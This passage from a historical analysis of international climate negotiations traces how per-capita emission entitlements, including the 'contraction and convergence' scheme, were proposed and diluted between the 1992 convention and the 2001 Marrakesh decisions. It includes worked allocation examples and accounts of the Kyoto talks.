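| Subject | Draft of December 1991 | Convention of May 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to the atmosphere | An "equal right" for all inhabitants of the planet | No equivalent |
| Long-term emissions | Convergence "at a common per capita level" | No equivalent |
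| Emissions per person | Immediate action by countries with "excessively high" rates (in brackets) | Developing countries' emissions "still relatively low" (preamble) |
| Growth in poor countries | Their net emissions "must grow" | Their share of global emissions "will grow" (preamble) |
| Rich countries' role | They "have the main responsibility" | They "should take the lead" (Article 3.1) |
| Basis for general commitments | "Particularly emission levels per capita" (in brackets) | Differentiated responsibilities, national priorities and circumstances (Article 4.1) |

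In the preamble, the parties note that emissions per person are low in developing countries but not that they are high elsewhere. They also acknowledge that most past and current emissions came from developed countries, without drawing a conclusion about liability. The wording on developing countries' share of global emissions changed from "must grow" to "will grow", which turned something close to a claim of right into a forecast.

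Under Article 3.1, the parties "should" act on the basis of equity and their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". In the December draft, states had "an obligation" to protect the climate, and one version of the principle linked differentiated responsibilities directly to convergence in per-capita emissions. Negotiators kept the differentiated responsibilities but removed the convergence, so the final text is compatible with almost any formula for sharing emissions, or with none.

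Mohan (2017), in *From Rio to Paris*, notes that Indian negotiators claim significant influence over this wording. They did argue for differentiation throughout the talks. But the phrase was already in the ministers' declaration of 1990, before India had a draft, and the meaning Dasgupta had tried to give it was lost.

India's ceiling would also have used emissions per person to decide when a country's duties should increase. Sweden had suggested another method, with perhaps five or six categories of country and agreed criteria for moving between them. The convention instead lists the industrialised countries in Annex I and allows changes to the list only with the consent of the country concerned. Saudi Arabia, which had opposed the ceiling because its emissions per person were so high, is not on the list.

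Article 4.2 applies to developed countries and the others listed in Annex I. They "shall" adopt national policies to limit their emissions and report on them in detail, and these duties are binding. The passage on how far emissions should fall is much weaker. There the parties recognise only that returning to "earlier levels" by the end of the decade would contribute to changing the long-term trend. A separate paragraph on reporting mentions the aim of returning to 1990 levels. Rajan calls the main provision "a masterpiece of obfuscation". The considerations listed in that provision include countries' different starting points, economic structures and resources, the need for economic growth, and "equitable and appropriate contributions" from each country, but not population.

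The 1990 level was only an aim, but it was still a form of grandfathering, because it measured each country against its own past emissions. India had accepted the same starting point in its draft, but only as a first step before deep cuts and eventual convergence. Without the later steps, the United States could have met the aim and still emitted about 5.3 tonnes of carbon per person, some fifteen times the level France had proposed for everyone.

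## Contraction and convergence

In 1991 India asked for countries' emissions per person to converge at a common ceiling, but it didn't specify the ceiling or a date for reaching it. Aubrey Meyer, a South African musician living in London, turned the idea into a way to calculate each country's allowance for each year. He had left music in 1990 and co-founded the Global Commons Institute to campaign at the UN climate talks.

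Meyer called his scheme "contraction and convergence". BBC News credited him in 2000 with pioneering the idea, though France and India had both proposed convergence in 1991. The institute added a timetable and a formula.

### A total and a date

The scheme leaves governments two things to negotiate. The first is the contraction, meaning the world's total emissions and how quickly they shrink. The second is the date of convergence, the year by which each state's share of the total must equal its share of the world's population.

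The Global Commons Institute's *The Kyoto Protocol and the Emergence of "Contraction and Convergence"* (1998) recommended bringing atmospheric carbon dioxide to 350 parts per million by 2100, with 450 as an upper limit. The 350 target allowed emissions of about 283 billion tonnes of carbon between 1990 and 2100, and the 450 limit allowed about 626 billion. The paper suggested 2045 as the convergence year, partly as a compromise between what countries could manage and what would look fair, and partly because the United Nations would turn 100 that year. The institute's later briefing, *Contraction & Convergence*, suggested a date between 2020 and 2050.

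If scientists decide that the carbon budget is too large, governments can lower the total without reopening the argument about shares, because the two are set separately. Every allowance then falls in the same proportion. The institute's draft treaty provided for a yearly review of the total, with changes taking effect five years later so that governments and firms could plan.

In its simplest form, the rule for a state's share is:

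*s*(*t*) = (1 − τ) × *s*₀ + τ × *p*

Here *s*₀ is the state's share of world emissions at the start, *p* is its share of world population, and τ (tau) is the fraction of the convergence period that has passed, which stays at 1 after the period ends. Multiplying the state's share for a given year by that year's world total gives its allowance in tonnes.

The institute's spreadsheet originally used a more complicated rule, with the linear one as an option. Each year it closed a growing part of the remaining gap between a country's share of emissions and its share of population, until it closed all of it in the final year. Users could adjust the speed, and the institute thought a setting of 4 gave "an even balance". But if population shares stay the same, that setting closes about three-quarters of the gap by the middle of a 45-year period, while the linear rule closes half. The later briefing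 specifies linear convergence, which gives high emitters larger entitlements over a period of that length.

The spreadsheet covered only industrial carbon dioxide. To account for deforestation, it subtracted 50 billion tonnes of carbon from the world budget without charging them to any country. The Global Commons Institute called this approach "both justifiable and politically helpful". It would have helped Brazil and Laos, which fared badly in the Centre for Science and Environment's tables because of their forest clearance.

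### What a later date is worth

Suppose that a country has 5 per cent of the world's people and 25 per cent of its emissions, and that the world total stays constant for 50 years. If convergence takes 20 years, the country's share falls steadily from 25 to 5 per cent, so it averages 15 per cent over that time. For the remaining 30 years it gets 5 per cent. Its share of the whole 50-year budget is:

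(20 × 15% + 30 × 5%) ÷ 50 = 9%

If convergence takes 40 years instead, the country gets 13 per cent:

(40 × 15% + 10 × 5%) ÷ 50 = 13%

Immediate equal shares would have given the country 5 per cent of the budget, and permanent grandfathering would have given it 25 per cent. It would also get 9 per cent if governments divided one-fifth of the budget by current emissions and four-fifths by population. With the 40-year period, they would in effect divide two-fifths by current emissions. A late convergence date therefore grandfathers part of the budget. The UN's *World Economic and Social Survey 2009*, in a passage that the Global Commons Institute reprinted, also describes the scheme as a combination of equal rights and grandfathering.

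A shrinking total raises both figures, because countries then emit more of the budget in the early years, when the high emitter's share is still large. If the total falls in a straight line to zero over the 50 years, countries use three-quarters of the budget in the first 25.

| Time to convergence | Share of budget, constant total | Share of budget, total falling to zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
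| 20 years | 9% | 12% |
| 40 years | 13% | 17% |
| Never | 25% | 25% |

The country gets fewer tonnes than it would under a constant total, because the budget is only half as large. But it loses about a third of its tonnes, while the rest of the world loses slightly more than half. To keep the country's share at 9 per cent, governments would have to shorten the convergence period from 20 years to about 11. A convergence date that seems a reasonable compromise when cuts are gentle therefore favours high emitters much more when cuts are steep.

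### Frozen populations and traded shares

Countries' shares of the world's population change during a convergence period that lasts for decades. The institute therefore proposed a "population cut-off year", after which further population growth would not affect a country's allowance. It feared that without one, people would see the scheme as rewarding governments for encouraging births. The Optimum Population Trust, a British group that wanted smaller populations, supported contraction and convergence on condition that it used population figures from a fixed date.

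The population cut-off could greatly reduce a fast-growing country's allowance. Suppose a country has 2 per cent of the world's people in the cut-off year and 3 per cent when convergence is complete. It would still receive 2 per cent of the total, so each inhabitant would have two-thirds of the average allowance, even though the scheme is meant to make allowances equal. For much of Africa, the cut-off year could matter as much as the convergence year.

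Countries could sell unused allowances, so the convergence date would mainly affect how much money changed hands. In the earlier two-country example, immediate equal shares would cost Arden, the rich country, $20 billion a year, or $800 billion over 40 years. If convergence takes 20 years, Arden's payments rise gradually from zero and total $600 billion over the 40 years. If it takes the full 40 years, they total $400 billion. Arden emits the same amount in all three cases.

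The institute's draft treaty would have limited this market. Countries could trade only a portion of each year's allowance, and no more than a year ahead. Airlines and shipping companies would have had to buy permits for international journeys, whose emissions were not included in any country's accounts. The draft also called allowances "quotas" instead of entitlements, to avoid suggesting that any state could own part of the atmosphere, though a state could still emit up to its quota or sell some of it.

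### Who endorsed it, and in what capacity

Meyer was a persistent lobbyist, and by 2009 the institute had collected dozens of pages of endorsements. They mix governments' positions with remarks by advisers and politicians, and they need some checking. (One entry makes Angela Merkel the president of Germany.)

Of the negotiating blocs, the African Group came closest to adopting the scheme. In August 1997, during the talks that led to Kyoto, Zimbabwe's delegate said on the group's behalf that a global ceiling on emissions "can only be achieved by adopting the principle of per capita emissions rights". Under the proposal, Annex I countries would reduce their emissions, and other countries' emissions would grow in a controlled way towards an agreed point of convergence. The group named no date for convergence. It also wanted the rights to "fully take into account the reality of population growth",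 which would be hard to reconcile with an early cut-off year for counting population. Zimbabwe made the demand again at Kyoto that December.

India had returned to convergence by 1995, when its environment minister told the first conference of the parties that equal rights to use carbon were fundamental to the convention. He called for a programme of convergence "on a per capita basis globally", again without setting a date. The institute says that India drew on its work, though India's 1991 draft shows that the government did not need Meyer to suggest the principle.

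China's place on the list is more doubtful. The Global Commons Institute wrote that in October 1997 Song Jian, the state councillor responsible for climate policy, had affirmed a position "precisely and explicitly consistent" with the scheme. In the speech, Song reported that many people, particularly scientists, thought emission standards should be per capita. He mentioned neither a global ceiling nor a convergence date, and he said China had no responsibility under the convention to reduce its emissions.

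The scheme's best-known supporter in Britain was an advisory body, the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. Its *Royal Commission calls for transformation in the UK's use of energy* (2000) described contraction and convergence as the best basis for future international action. The Queen appointed the commission and the government paid for it, but it was independent and could only make recommendations. It proposed tradable national quotas and a ceiling of 550 parts per million, well above the institute's limit. The Centre for Science and Environment's *Per capita emissions of nations should converge by 2050, says UK commission* likened this proposal to the positions of India and the G-77. That seems to overstate the G-77's support for per-capita equity, which the group had declined to adopt in 1991.

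On the commission's assumptions, Britain would have to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by almost 60 per cent by the middle of the century. Down To Earth's *Equity first* reported that the same assumptions required a cut of almost 80 per cent by 2100. The government adopted the 60 per cent target but not the international rule it was based on, which a House of Commons committee called inconsistent. Tony Blair, the prime minister, wrote only that the proposal "makes an important contribution to the debate".

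Other names in the Global Commons Institute's collection carry very different weight:

| Supporter | Capacity | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 2005 | National government at a UN climate conference | Equal entitlements under contraction and convergence |
| South Asian leaders, 2008 | Joint declaration by eight governments | Convergence of per-capita emissions, with no date |
| European Parliament, 1998 | Legislature, which does not negotiate for the European Union | A global limit and convergence by an agreed date |
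| German Advisory Council on Global Change, 2003 | Advisers to the German government | Allocating emission rights by contraction and convergence |
| Joke Waller-Hunter, 2003 | Head of the UN climate secretariat | Said the convention's goal "inevitably requires" it |
| Jan Pronk, 2000 | Dutch environment minister | Described what would follow "if we agree" to per-capita allowances |

Government support came mostly from countries whose shares would have grown. In industrialised countries, support came mainly from advisers, legislators and individual ministers. Sweden went somewhat further. Its official climate report of 2001 said that emissions "should converge towards equal emissions per inhabitant", though the report was not a treaty proposal.

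### Past emissions and the grandfathered start

The formula starts from current emissions and leaves out earlier ones. The institute accepted that industrialised countries had a historic debt, and in its 1998 draft it asked for a study of how to calculate that debt. The institute later argued that governments could compensate developing countries by making convergence faster relative to contraction. Rajendra Pachauri, who then chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, made the same argument.

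Faster convergence can only partly compensate for past emissions, because no convergence date gives a country less than its population share. Even immediate convergence would give Arden 8 billion tonnes over 40 years, whereas it would owe 20 billion tonnes if past emissions counted in full. Real countries would face a similar gap. In *Climate Fairness and Growth*, Hale, Halling and colleagues calculated equal cumulative shares per person for 162 countries and found that most advanced economies had strongly negative budgets left. Negative budgets are also hard to negotiate. According to the institute, the World Bank considered cumulative per-capita shares in 1992, found that industrialised countries had negative shares, and judged shares based on national income more feasible.

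Benito Müller, a climate policy researcher, objected in openDemocracy's *Where justice and realism meet* that the scheme starts from grandfathering and reaches the fair allocation only later. Poor countries would miss out on spare permits to sell when they most needed the money. Müller thought the world could afford equal shares at once if countries could trade permits. He estimated that this would cost rich countries less than they were already spending on development aid. Without trading, they would have to cut their emissions by 60 to 80 per cent within five years, which he called wholly unrealistic.

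But he expected rich countries to resist. Their citizens could say that they and their grandparents had worked for what they had, without knowing that emissions did any harm. He therefore proposed a compromise in which, from the first year, every country's allowance would be a weighted average of its grandfathered and per-capita shares. Countries would score the competing proposals, and each country's scores would count in proportion to its population.

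Meyer replied in openDemocracy's *The only game in town* that his scheme removes grandfathered rights "from day one", and that his model could calculate an immediate convergence if governments wanted one. Both men described the formula correctly, because the opening shares are grandfathered and become less so every year. In the 50-year example with a constant total, a mix of one-fifth grandfathering and four-fifths equal shares gives the high emitter 9 per cent of the budget, the same as a 20-year convergence. But Müller's mix would cut the country's share from 25 to 9 per cent in the first year, so poor countries would receive money much sooner, and the scheme would be much harder to get through a rich country's parliament.

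Most studies of fair shares still use paths that begin at current emissions instead of equitable levels, according to *Effects of emissions allocations and ambition assessments immediately based on equity* (Robiou du Pont et al., 2023). Researchers can also favour high emitters without intending to. *Climate justice and a fair allocation of national greenhouse gas emissions* criticises a method that gives some high-emitting countries two to three times as many allowances per person as India or Ghana, even though the method's designers reject grandfathering.

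### Early limits and spare permits

Every country has an allowance from the first year, including countries that emit very little. In *Exploring Climate Regimes for Differentiation of Future Commitments*, den Elzen contrasts this universal participation with a "multi-stage" regime, which countries would join gradually. Müller feared that contraction and convergence would impose early cuts even on the least developed countries.

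Under the linear rule, he seems to have worried about the wrong countries. By his figures, people in Sierra Leone emitted about 0.12 tonnes each, and the world average was about 1.1 tonnes. If convergence took 40 years, Sierra Leone's share would grow by about a fifth in the first year alone, so its allowance would rise even if the world total was falling quickly. The share of a developing country that emits 80 per cent of the world average per person would grow by only about 0.6 per cent in the first year. If the world total fell by 2 per cent a year, that country would have to start cutting emissions immediately or buy permits.

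The institute regarded universal limits as a strength, because the United States was demanding that developing countries take part. It also pointed out that limits could leave room for growth. In one of its scenarios, with convergence by 2030, developing countries' combined emissions grew by 3 per cent a year until then. But that is a combined figure, and the results for India could be very different from those for a country whose per-capita emissions were already close to the world average.

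Sierra Leone's allowance, by contrast, would soon exceed anything it was likely to emit, and it could sell the rest without having cut anything. Critics call these spare permits excess allowances and object to paying for reductions that nobody has made. The sales would not raise emissions above the agreed total, which already includes the spare permits, but they would move money from rich countries to poor ones. People disagree about whether that is a fault. Müller called the spare permits "legitimate", and Agarwal and Narain had wanted poor countries to receive such payments from the start.

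*Common but differentiated convergence (CDC)* (Höhne, den Elzen and Weiss, 2006) proposed a variant that deals with both early limits and excess allowances. Annex I countries' allowances converge to a low level per person over a set period, such as 40 years. Each developing country's allowances converge to the same level over the same length of time, but starting only when its emissions per person reach a certain percentage above the world average. Until then, it may accept a voluntary target that lets it sell permits if it beats the target and faces no penalty if it misses.

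The choice of threshold depends on how much warming governments will accept. To hold greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, countries would have to join roughly when they reached the world average and converge to about 3 tonnes per person. For 650 parts per million, they could wait until they were 50 per cent above the average and converge to about 4.5 tonnes.

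This revives what Dasgupta wanted for India in 1991, a common duty that begins at different times. The country at 80 per cent of the world average would no longer face an immediate limit. Sierra Leone, however, would lose most of its permit income, because a country below the threshold has no automatic allowance to sell. Höhne and colleagues thus remove one of rich countries' main objections, partly at the expense of the poorest countries.

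### Rich people in poor countries

National averages can also shield rich people from emission limits in countries with many poor people, because the low emissions of the poor offset the high emissions of the rich. In a country of 100 people where 90 poor people emit 1 tonne each and 10 rich people emit 15 tonnes each, the average is 2.4 tonnes. If the common allowance is 3 tonnes per person, the country has 60 tonnes to spare, even though each of the ten rich people emits five times the allowance.

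The UN survey describes an alternative, proposed by Chakravarty and others in 2008, that sets the same emissions cap for every individual in the world. Each country's allocation is the sum of its people's emissions, with anyone above the cap counted at the cap. With a cap of 3 tonnes, the imaginary country would get 90 tonnes for its poor and 30 for its rich, or 120 in total. It currently emits 240 tonnes, so it would have to halve its emissions instead of selling permits. Governments would need to know how emissions are distributed within each country, which is much harder to establish than a population figure.

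The institute's 1998 draft said that contraction and convergence "applies within countries as well as between them", and that permit sales must not harm disadvantaged people. But the formula gives each government a single national figure, and the draft contained no rule for dividing it among the country's residents.

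## The dispute over emission entitlements at Kyoto and Marrakesh, 1997–2001

When Zimbabwe asked for per-capita emission rights in August 1997, governments had already agreed to negotiate something narrower. The Berlin Mandate, which they adopted in 1995, called for a new protocol with numerical emission targets for the Annex I countries. It also ruled out "any new commitments" for all other countries (Depledge 2000, *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol*).

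A per-capita rule gives every state an allowance, but under the mandate most states would have none. Governments still tried to bring population into both the formula for sharing out the rich countries' targets and the rules for trading emissions.

### The Senate's condition

In July 1997 the United States Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. The Byrd–Hagel resolution said that the United States should not sign a protocol that set new limits for Annex I countries unless it also committed developing countries to specific, scheduled limits in the same period. It also said that the country should not sign anything that would seriously harm its economy.

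The resolution was not law, but a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and no president could expect to get that for terms the Senate had unanimously opposed. In October, Bill Clinton announced a negotiating position that included "meaningful participation" by developing countries.

Meyer (2008), in *The Economics of Climate Change*, argued that the resolution in effect called for contraction and convergence. He admitted that people considered this claim notorious. He reasoned that the Senate wanted limits for all countries in a single agreement, and that no other method of setting them was simple enough to negotiate.

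Meyer had a point about coverage, because the senators asked for commitments to "limit or reduce" emissions, and India could have met that condition with a ceiling well above its current level. But the resolution did not mention population or any other basis for dividing emissions, and targets based on each country's projected growth would have satisfied it equally well. The resolution's economic condition also counts against his reading, because under contraction and convergence the United States would have had to make deep cuts or buy more permits from poorer countries each year.

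### Emissions per person as a way to share the cut

Several industrialised countries thought equal percentage cuts were unfair. Norway proposed a formula based on emissions per unit of economic output, income per person and emissions per person. Japan proposed a basic cut of 5 per cent, with smaller cuts for countries whose emissions were already low per person or per unit of output.

These formulas used emissions per person to adjust the size of a country's cut, but the cut still started from its existing emissions. Suppose the average industrialised country emits 15 tonnes per person and the average cut is 5 per cent. If cuts are proportional to emissions per person, a country at 20 tonnes cuts 6.7 per cent and a country at 10 tonnes cuts 3.3 per cent. They end up at about 18.7 and 9.7 tonnes, so the gap shrinks from 10 tonnes to 9, compared with 9.5 if both had cut 5 per cent. When the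 average cut is this small, even a formula based entirely on emissions per person leaves the original differences almost intact.

In the end, governments negotiated their Kyoto targets instead of adopting a formula. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–11 December 1997* (1997), written by a reporting service that covers UN environmental talks, describes how Raúl Estrada Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the negotiations, found out what each delegation would accept and then circulated a list of targets. The Bulletin likened the process to a bargain-basement auction, and one observer called it Estrada's "black box".

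Estrada's list of 9 December had Russia and Ukraine cutting their emissions by 5 per cent. On the last night, both said their targets should be 100 per cent of their 1990 emissions, which meant no cut, and Russia's final target was set at that level.

### Why the targets amounted to grandfathering

The Kyoto Protocol gave each Annex I country an "assigned amount", a quantity of greenhouse gases that it must not exceed over the five years from 2008 to 2012:

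assigned amount = 5 × target percentage × emissions in 1990

The European Union's target was 92 per cent of its 1990 emissions, the United States' was 93 and Japan's was 94. Australia was allowed 108 per cent and Iceland 110, the highest of any country. A country that emitted 1,000 million tonnes in 1990 and had a target of 93 per cent therefore had an assigned amount of 4,650 million tonnes for the five-year commitment period.

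The highest Kyoto percentage was only about a fifth larger than the lowest, while countries' emissions per person differed far more. Applied to 1989 carbon emissions per person, with populations unchanged, the Kyoto percentages would have reduced an American's emissions from 5.34 tonnes to about 4.97 and a Briton's from 2.72 to 2.50. The American would have gone from emitting 1.96 times as much as the Briton to 1.98 times as much. Britain later took on a deeper cut when the EU's members redistributed their targets among themselves.

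Kyoto mostly grandfathered emissions, since a country's 1990 emissions determined most of its allowance. Governments bargained over the percentages applied to those emissions, and the percentages differed between countries. Population had no formal role in the calculation.

Some of the details also favoured countries with high emissions in 1990. Australia persuaded the conference to let a country count emissions from land clearance in its 1990 total if its land and forests had been a net source of emissions that year. Such a country would get a larger allowance if it had cleared more forest in 1990. Iceland, by contrast, started from a low base because it had acted to reduce emissions before 1990, and it did not think it could keep its increase to even 10 per cent.

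Russia's target was more valuable. Its emissions had fallen by roughly a third since 1990, mostly because its economy had collapsed, and the protocol let it sell the permits it did not use. Samoa warned that such sales, which critics called "hot air", could let countries evade their targets on a large scale. Critics of contraction and convergence objected to spare permits, but at Kyoto rich countries accepted them for Russia, which had them because of its past emissions. So dislike of spare permits can't fully explain why rich countries rejected a per-capita rule.

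The per-capita schemes started from a global ceiling, but Kyoto's total was the sum of the national targets. Tuvalu's delegate pointed out that the draft included a collective cut of 6 per cent, although the national figures added up to 5.2. Estrada replied that 6 per cent had been an estimate. The negotiators then changed the collective figure to "at least 5%" and kept the national targets the same.

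### What the G-77 and China opposed

To benefit from a per-capita entitlement as its advocates intended, a developing country would need an allowance in tonnes for a definite period, a market in which to sell any unused part, and a legal way to join that market. The G-77 and China, the developing countries' main negotiating group, resisted all three at Kyoto.

The group objected first to emission budgets, which limit a country's total emissions over several years instead of in a single target year. It said that the Berlin Mandate did not mention budgets, and it had written a paper giving six reasons to reject them. Negotiators eventually renamed the "budget periods" "commitment periods", partly to clear up confusion over terms, but the group still objected to defining a fixed amount for each period. The dispute concerned rich countries' targets, since no developing country would get a budget.

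Speaking for the group, India also opposed trading, arguing that it lay outside the Berlin Mandate and would not reduce emissions. The group had reason to worry, since a rich country could buy Russia's spare permits instead of cutting its own emissions. But the Centre's 1991 scheme depended on trading.

The draft protocol also contained an article on voluntary commitments, under which any developing country could have taken on a target and traded emissions. The United States said that such a target could be a "growth budget", set above the country's current emissions. Mexico wanted volunteers to have full access to trading but face no penalties if they missed their targets. Samoa, speaking for the small island states among others, supported the article.

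China replied that the commitments were voluntary in name only and would endanger the status of any country that accepted them. Uganda's delegate predicted that they would not stay voluntary. India complained that the article would create a category of countries that the 1992 convention did not recognise. Brazil, Bangladesh and several oil exporters also wanted to delete the article, and Estrada dropped it for lack of consensus.

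New Zealand went further and asked for binding limits on all but the poorest developing countries after 2014. The G-77 and China rejected this, citing their low emissions per person, and refused to discuss any ceiling at least until rich countries had met their own commitments. Brazil's delegate said, "until you deliver, we don't discuss". In 1991, India had used the same low figures to argue for a common ceiling.

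This position may have been consistent. No one had agreed to base targets on population, so countries would have negotiated any voluntary target in 1997 from their projected emissions. A developing country that accepted one might have given up its claim to an equal share. It was reasonable for India to refuse to join a market until it knew its allowance. But the refusal also meant that the protocol set no allowances for developing countries, so those demanding fair entitlements had few provisions in the text to build on.

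### The last night at Kyoto

The committee negotiating the protocol met for the last time on the evening of 10 December. It adjourned so that delegates could read Estrada's final draft, and began going through the text at about one in the morning. Delegates soon stalled on the targets article because of three paragraphs on emissions trading. One allowed trading, and the other two added any emissions a country bought to its assigned amount and subtracted any it sold.

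China proposed deleting all three paragraphs on trading, with support from India, Saudi Arabia, Iran, Nigeria and others. India added that trading should be based on "equitably allocated entitlements". Fourteen countries, including developing countries such as Argentina, Samoa and South Korea, wanted to keep the paragraphs as they were. As a compromise, Britain proposed that trading could not start until the conference had agreed on rules for it.

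India accepted the British idea and then tried to specify what the rules should cover by proposing to add the words "for equitable allocation of initial entitlements for such emissions trading". According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Uganda, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Zimbabwe, Zambia, Iran and Colombia supported the amendment.

India's text did not mention population or specify whether the entitlements would go to every country or only to the industrialised countries that were allowed to trade. Saudi Arabia had strongly opposed a common per-capita ceiling in 1991 and seems unlikely to have come to favour one, so its support for the text suggests how loosely delegates could read it. The Saudis may simply have wanted to block emissions trading or delay the protocol.

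Zimbabwe's delegate, speaking for the African Group, asked for a reference to a global ceiling on entitlements and to contraction and convergence. She said, "you cannot talk about trading if there are not entitlements". China later called equitable rules a matter of human rights.

The United States objected strongly to India's wording, saying it would make the system unworkable. The Bulletin does not record its reasons, but one was probably that the protocol's targets already determined how much each country had available to trade. An "equitable allocation of initial entitlements" would have reopened those targets only hours after governments had settled them, or held up trading until they agreed on another set. The United States had accepted a deeper cut than it first offered partly because it expected to be able to buy permits abroad. Its delegate did say that governments might want to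 consider elements of the Indian and Zimbabwean proposals in the future.

Estrada suggested moving the main trading paragraph into a separate article, but the argument continued. He warned delegates that they might be about to "blow up" the whole agreement, and suspended the meeting.

After the break, Estrada presented the separate article, then numbered 16 *bis* and later Article 17 of the final protocol. The conference would define "the relevant principles, modalities, rules and guidelines" for trading, especially for verification, reporting and accountability. Countries with targets could trade to help meet them, as a supplement to action at home. Estrada called this the only possible consensus. The committee accepted it and finished the protocol at 10.15 that morning.

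India got a delay, because the conference still had to write the rules. The word "principles" may also have been a concession to India, because the earlier compromise had mentioned only rules and guidelines. But the new article did not mention equitable allocation, entitlements or a global ceiling.

The Bulletin described the debate partly as a tactic by which India and China ambushed the United States on trading, slowed its introduction, and wore out the supporters of voluntary commitments before the article on those commitments came up. This may well be right about the timing. But India had demanded per-capita convergence in 1991 and again in 1995, so it did not invent the principle for the occasion. It could want equal entitlements and also be content with a fight that kept new obligations away from developing countries.

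### Was there a consensus on the principle?

In the 2008 collection, Meyer of the Global Commons Institute gives a different account of the night. He presents the exchange as contraction and convergence (C&C) "at the climax" of the negotiations, and urges governments not to repeat the error of ignoring "the C&C consensus" at Kyoto.

His evidence is an extract from the transcript. Zimbabwe's delegate makes her proposal, and Estrada asks the United States to respond. Jonathan Pershing, replying for the United States, describes contraction and convergence, along with India's ideas, as "elements for the future, elements perhaps for a next agreement", and adds that governments "may ultimately" all want to take them up.

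The extract fits the Bulletin's account, in which the Americans also mention future consideration, but it leaves out their strong objection to India's text, which the Bulletin reports just before that remark. Even on their own, Pershing's words do not amount to agreement, because "perhaps" and "may" commit a government to nothing, and negotiators often call a proposal a matter for the future when they want it out of the present text. Neither account shows anyone else from the large industrialised countries endorsing the idea. If governments had reached a consensus on contraction and convergence, Estrada would not have had to suspend the meeting and write an article without it.

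The United States heard a formal proposal for per-capita convergence and refused to put the principle into the Kyoto Protocol, but it did not reject the principle permanently.

### The equity paragraphs of 2000

Because the trading rules were unfinished, developing countries could raise the question of entitlements again. At a summit in Durban in September 1998, leaders of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than a hundred mostly developing countries, said that emissions trading should begin only after governments had agreed on an equitable initial allocation of entitlements to all countries. This was broader than India's amendment at Kyoto because it explicitly called for every country to receive an allocation. However, it did not say that population should determine the size of each allocation, and a declaration by the movement could not bind the industrialised countries.

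Governments had agreed to finish the rules by November 2000, at a conference in The Hague. The rules covered emissions trading and two ways of earning credit for projects abroad. Joint implementation was for projects in other industrialised countries, and the clean development mechanism was for projects in developing ones.

The successive drafts issued as the UNFCCC's *Mechanisms pursuant to Articles 6, 12 and 17 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2000) show how the equity wording changed. The joint implementation section of the 1 August version said that equity "relates to equitable emission entitlements" and that emissions per person in rich and poor countries should follow "a converging path". It also stated that Kyoto had created no entitlement for Annex I countries. Marks around both passages showed that at least one government had expressed reservations.

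On 3 October, a longer version appeared in the UNFCCC draft on the clean development mechanism. It added the words "per capita", calling for "equitable per capita emission entitlements" for developing countries. It also kept the converging path and warned against "freezing or perpetuating past and present inequities". By the end of the month, the chairmen had shortened the text.

| Text | Entitlements | Emissions per person | Status |
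|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2000 | "Equitable emission entitlements"; none created for Annex I | Rich and poor countries on "a converging path" | Reservations noted |
| 3 October 2000 | "Equitable per capita emission entitlements" for developing countries | "A converging path"; reduce "per capita inequities" | In brackets |
| 26–27 October 2000 | "Equitable per capita emission entitlements" for developing countries | Reduce "per capita inequities" | In brackets |
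| 10 November 2001 | None created for Annex I | Narrow "per capita differences" | Adopted, in the preamble |

Down To Earth's *Southern proposals on equity mysteriously disappear* accused the chairmen of cutting the text without negotiation. The magazine linked the cuts to a protest by the G-77 chair, Sani Zangon Daura, who said that chairmen had no authority "to delete proposals desired by sovereign governments". His statement did not name the deleted proposals, and the Nigerian delegate who read it out refused to say more.

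The drafts support most of the complaint. They no longer contained the sentence on the converging path or the warning about freezing inequities. But the chairmen had kept the phrase that mattered most to a per-capita claim, "equitable per capita emission entitlements". It still appeared in the UNFCCC draft of 26 October on the clean development mechanism and the UNFCCC draft of 27 October on joint implementation. Down To Earth also wrote that the new text did not mention the need for industrialised countries to contract their emissions, although the text still said that they would "continue to limit and reduce" them.

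Even the longer version would have had little legal force. It listed considerations to guide governments in using the project mechanisms and gave no country an allowance. Down To Earth conceded that the text affirmed the principles without creating an obligation.

### What Marrakesh denied and what it encouraged

The Hague conference ended without agreement, and in March 2001 George W. Bush's administration rejected the protocol. Nearly every other large industrialised country then had to ratify, because the protocol could take effect only if Annex I countries with 55 per cent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions joined. This gave Japan and Russia a great deal of bargaining power.

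Ministers reached a political deal in Bonn in July 2001. The UNFCCC's *Draft decision -/CP.7 (Mechanisms)* (2001) put three plus signs beside the two phrases on entitlements and per-capita differences. GISPRI, a Japanese research institute, explained that the signs meant ministers had agreed on the wording. The UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its seventh session* (2002) records that Jan Pronk, the outgoing president, told delegates in Marrakesh that autumn that the conference had to turn the deal into legal language.

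The resulting agreement, the UNFCCC's *Decision 15/CP.7* (2001), recognises in its preamble that Kyoto gave Annex I countries no "right, title or entitlement" to emit. It also emphasises that these countries shall act at home to reduce emissions "in a manner conducive to narrowing per capita differences" between developed and developing countries.

The first phrase protected developing countries by making it very hard for a rich country to sustain a claim, in later talks, that Kyoto had recognised its 1990 share as its property and that others would have to compensate it for any loss. An assigned amount is a limit that a country has promised not to exceed, and such a promise does not by itself give the country a right against everyone else.

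But the denial transferred nothing to developing countries. It covered only Annex I, and the accompanying bracketed language on per-capita entitlements for poor countries had disappeared. Industrialised countries could still use their allowances much as if they owned them. The same decision let them trade "assigned amount units", so a country with spare units could sell them. And a rich country hardly needed a property right to defend its share in later periods, because the protocol allowed no change to a country's target without that country's written consent.

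The "shall" in the second phrase applies to taking domestic action, and it is qualified. Countries act "in accordance with national circumstances" and "with a view to" reducing emissions in a way that is "conducive to" smaller differences. The text sets no level, date or method of calculation. If a rich country at 12 tonnes per person cuts its emissions by 5 per cent and a poor one stays at 2 tonnes, the difference falls from 10 tonnes to 9.4, and the rich country has done what the phrase describes. Negotiators had also replaced the "inequities" of the 2000 drafts with "differences", which does not imply unfairness.

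Both phrases are in the preamble to a conference decision, not in the protocol. Governments chose this placement. Article 17 required the conference to define the principles for trading, so governments could have put a principle of equitable allocation among the operative rules. They did this with another idea from the same preamble, that trading should only supplement action at home. The first operative paragraph repeats that idea, and later ones require countries to report on it. No operative paragraph mentions entitlements or emissions per person.

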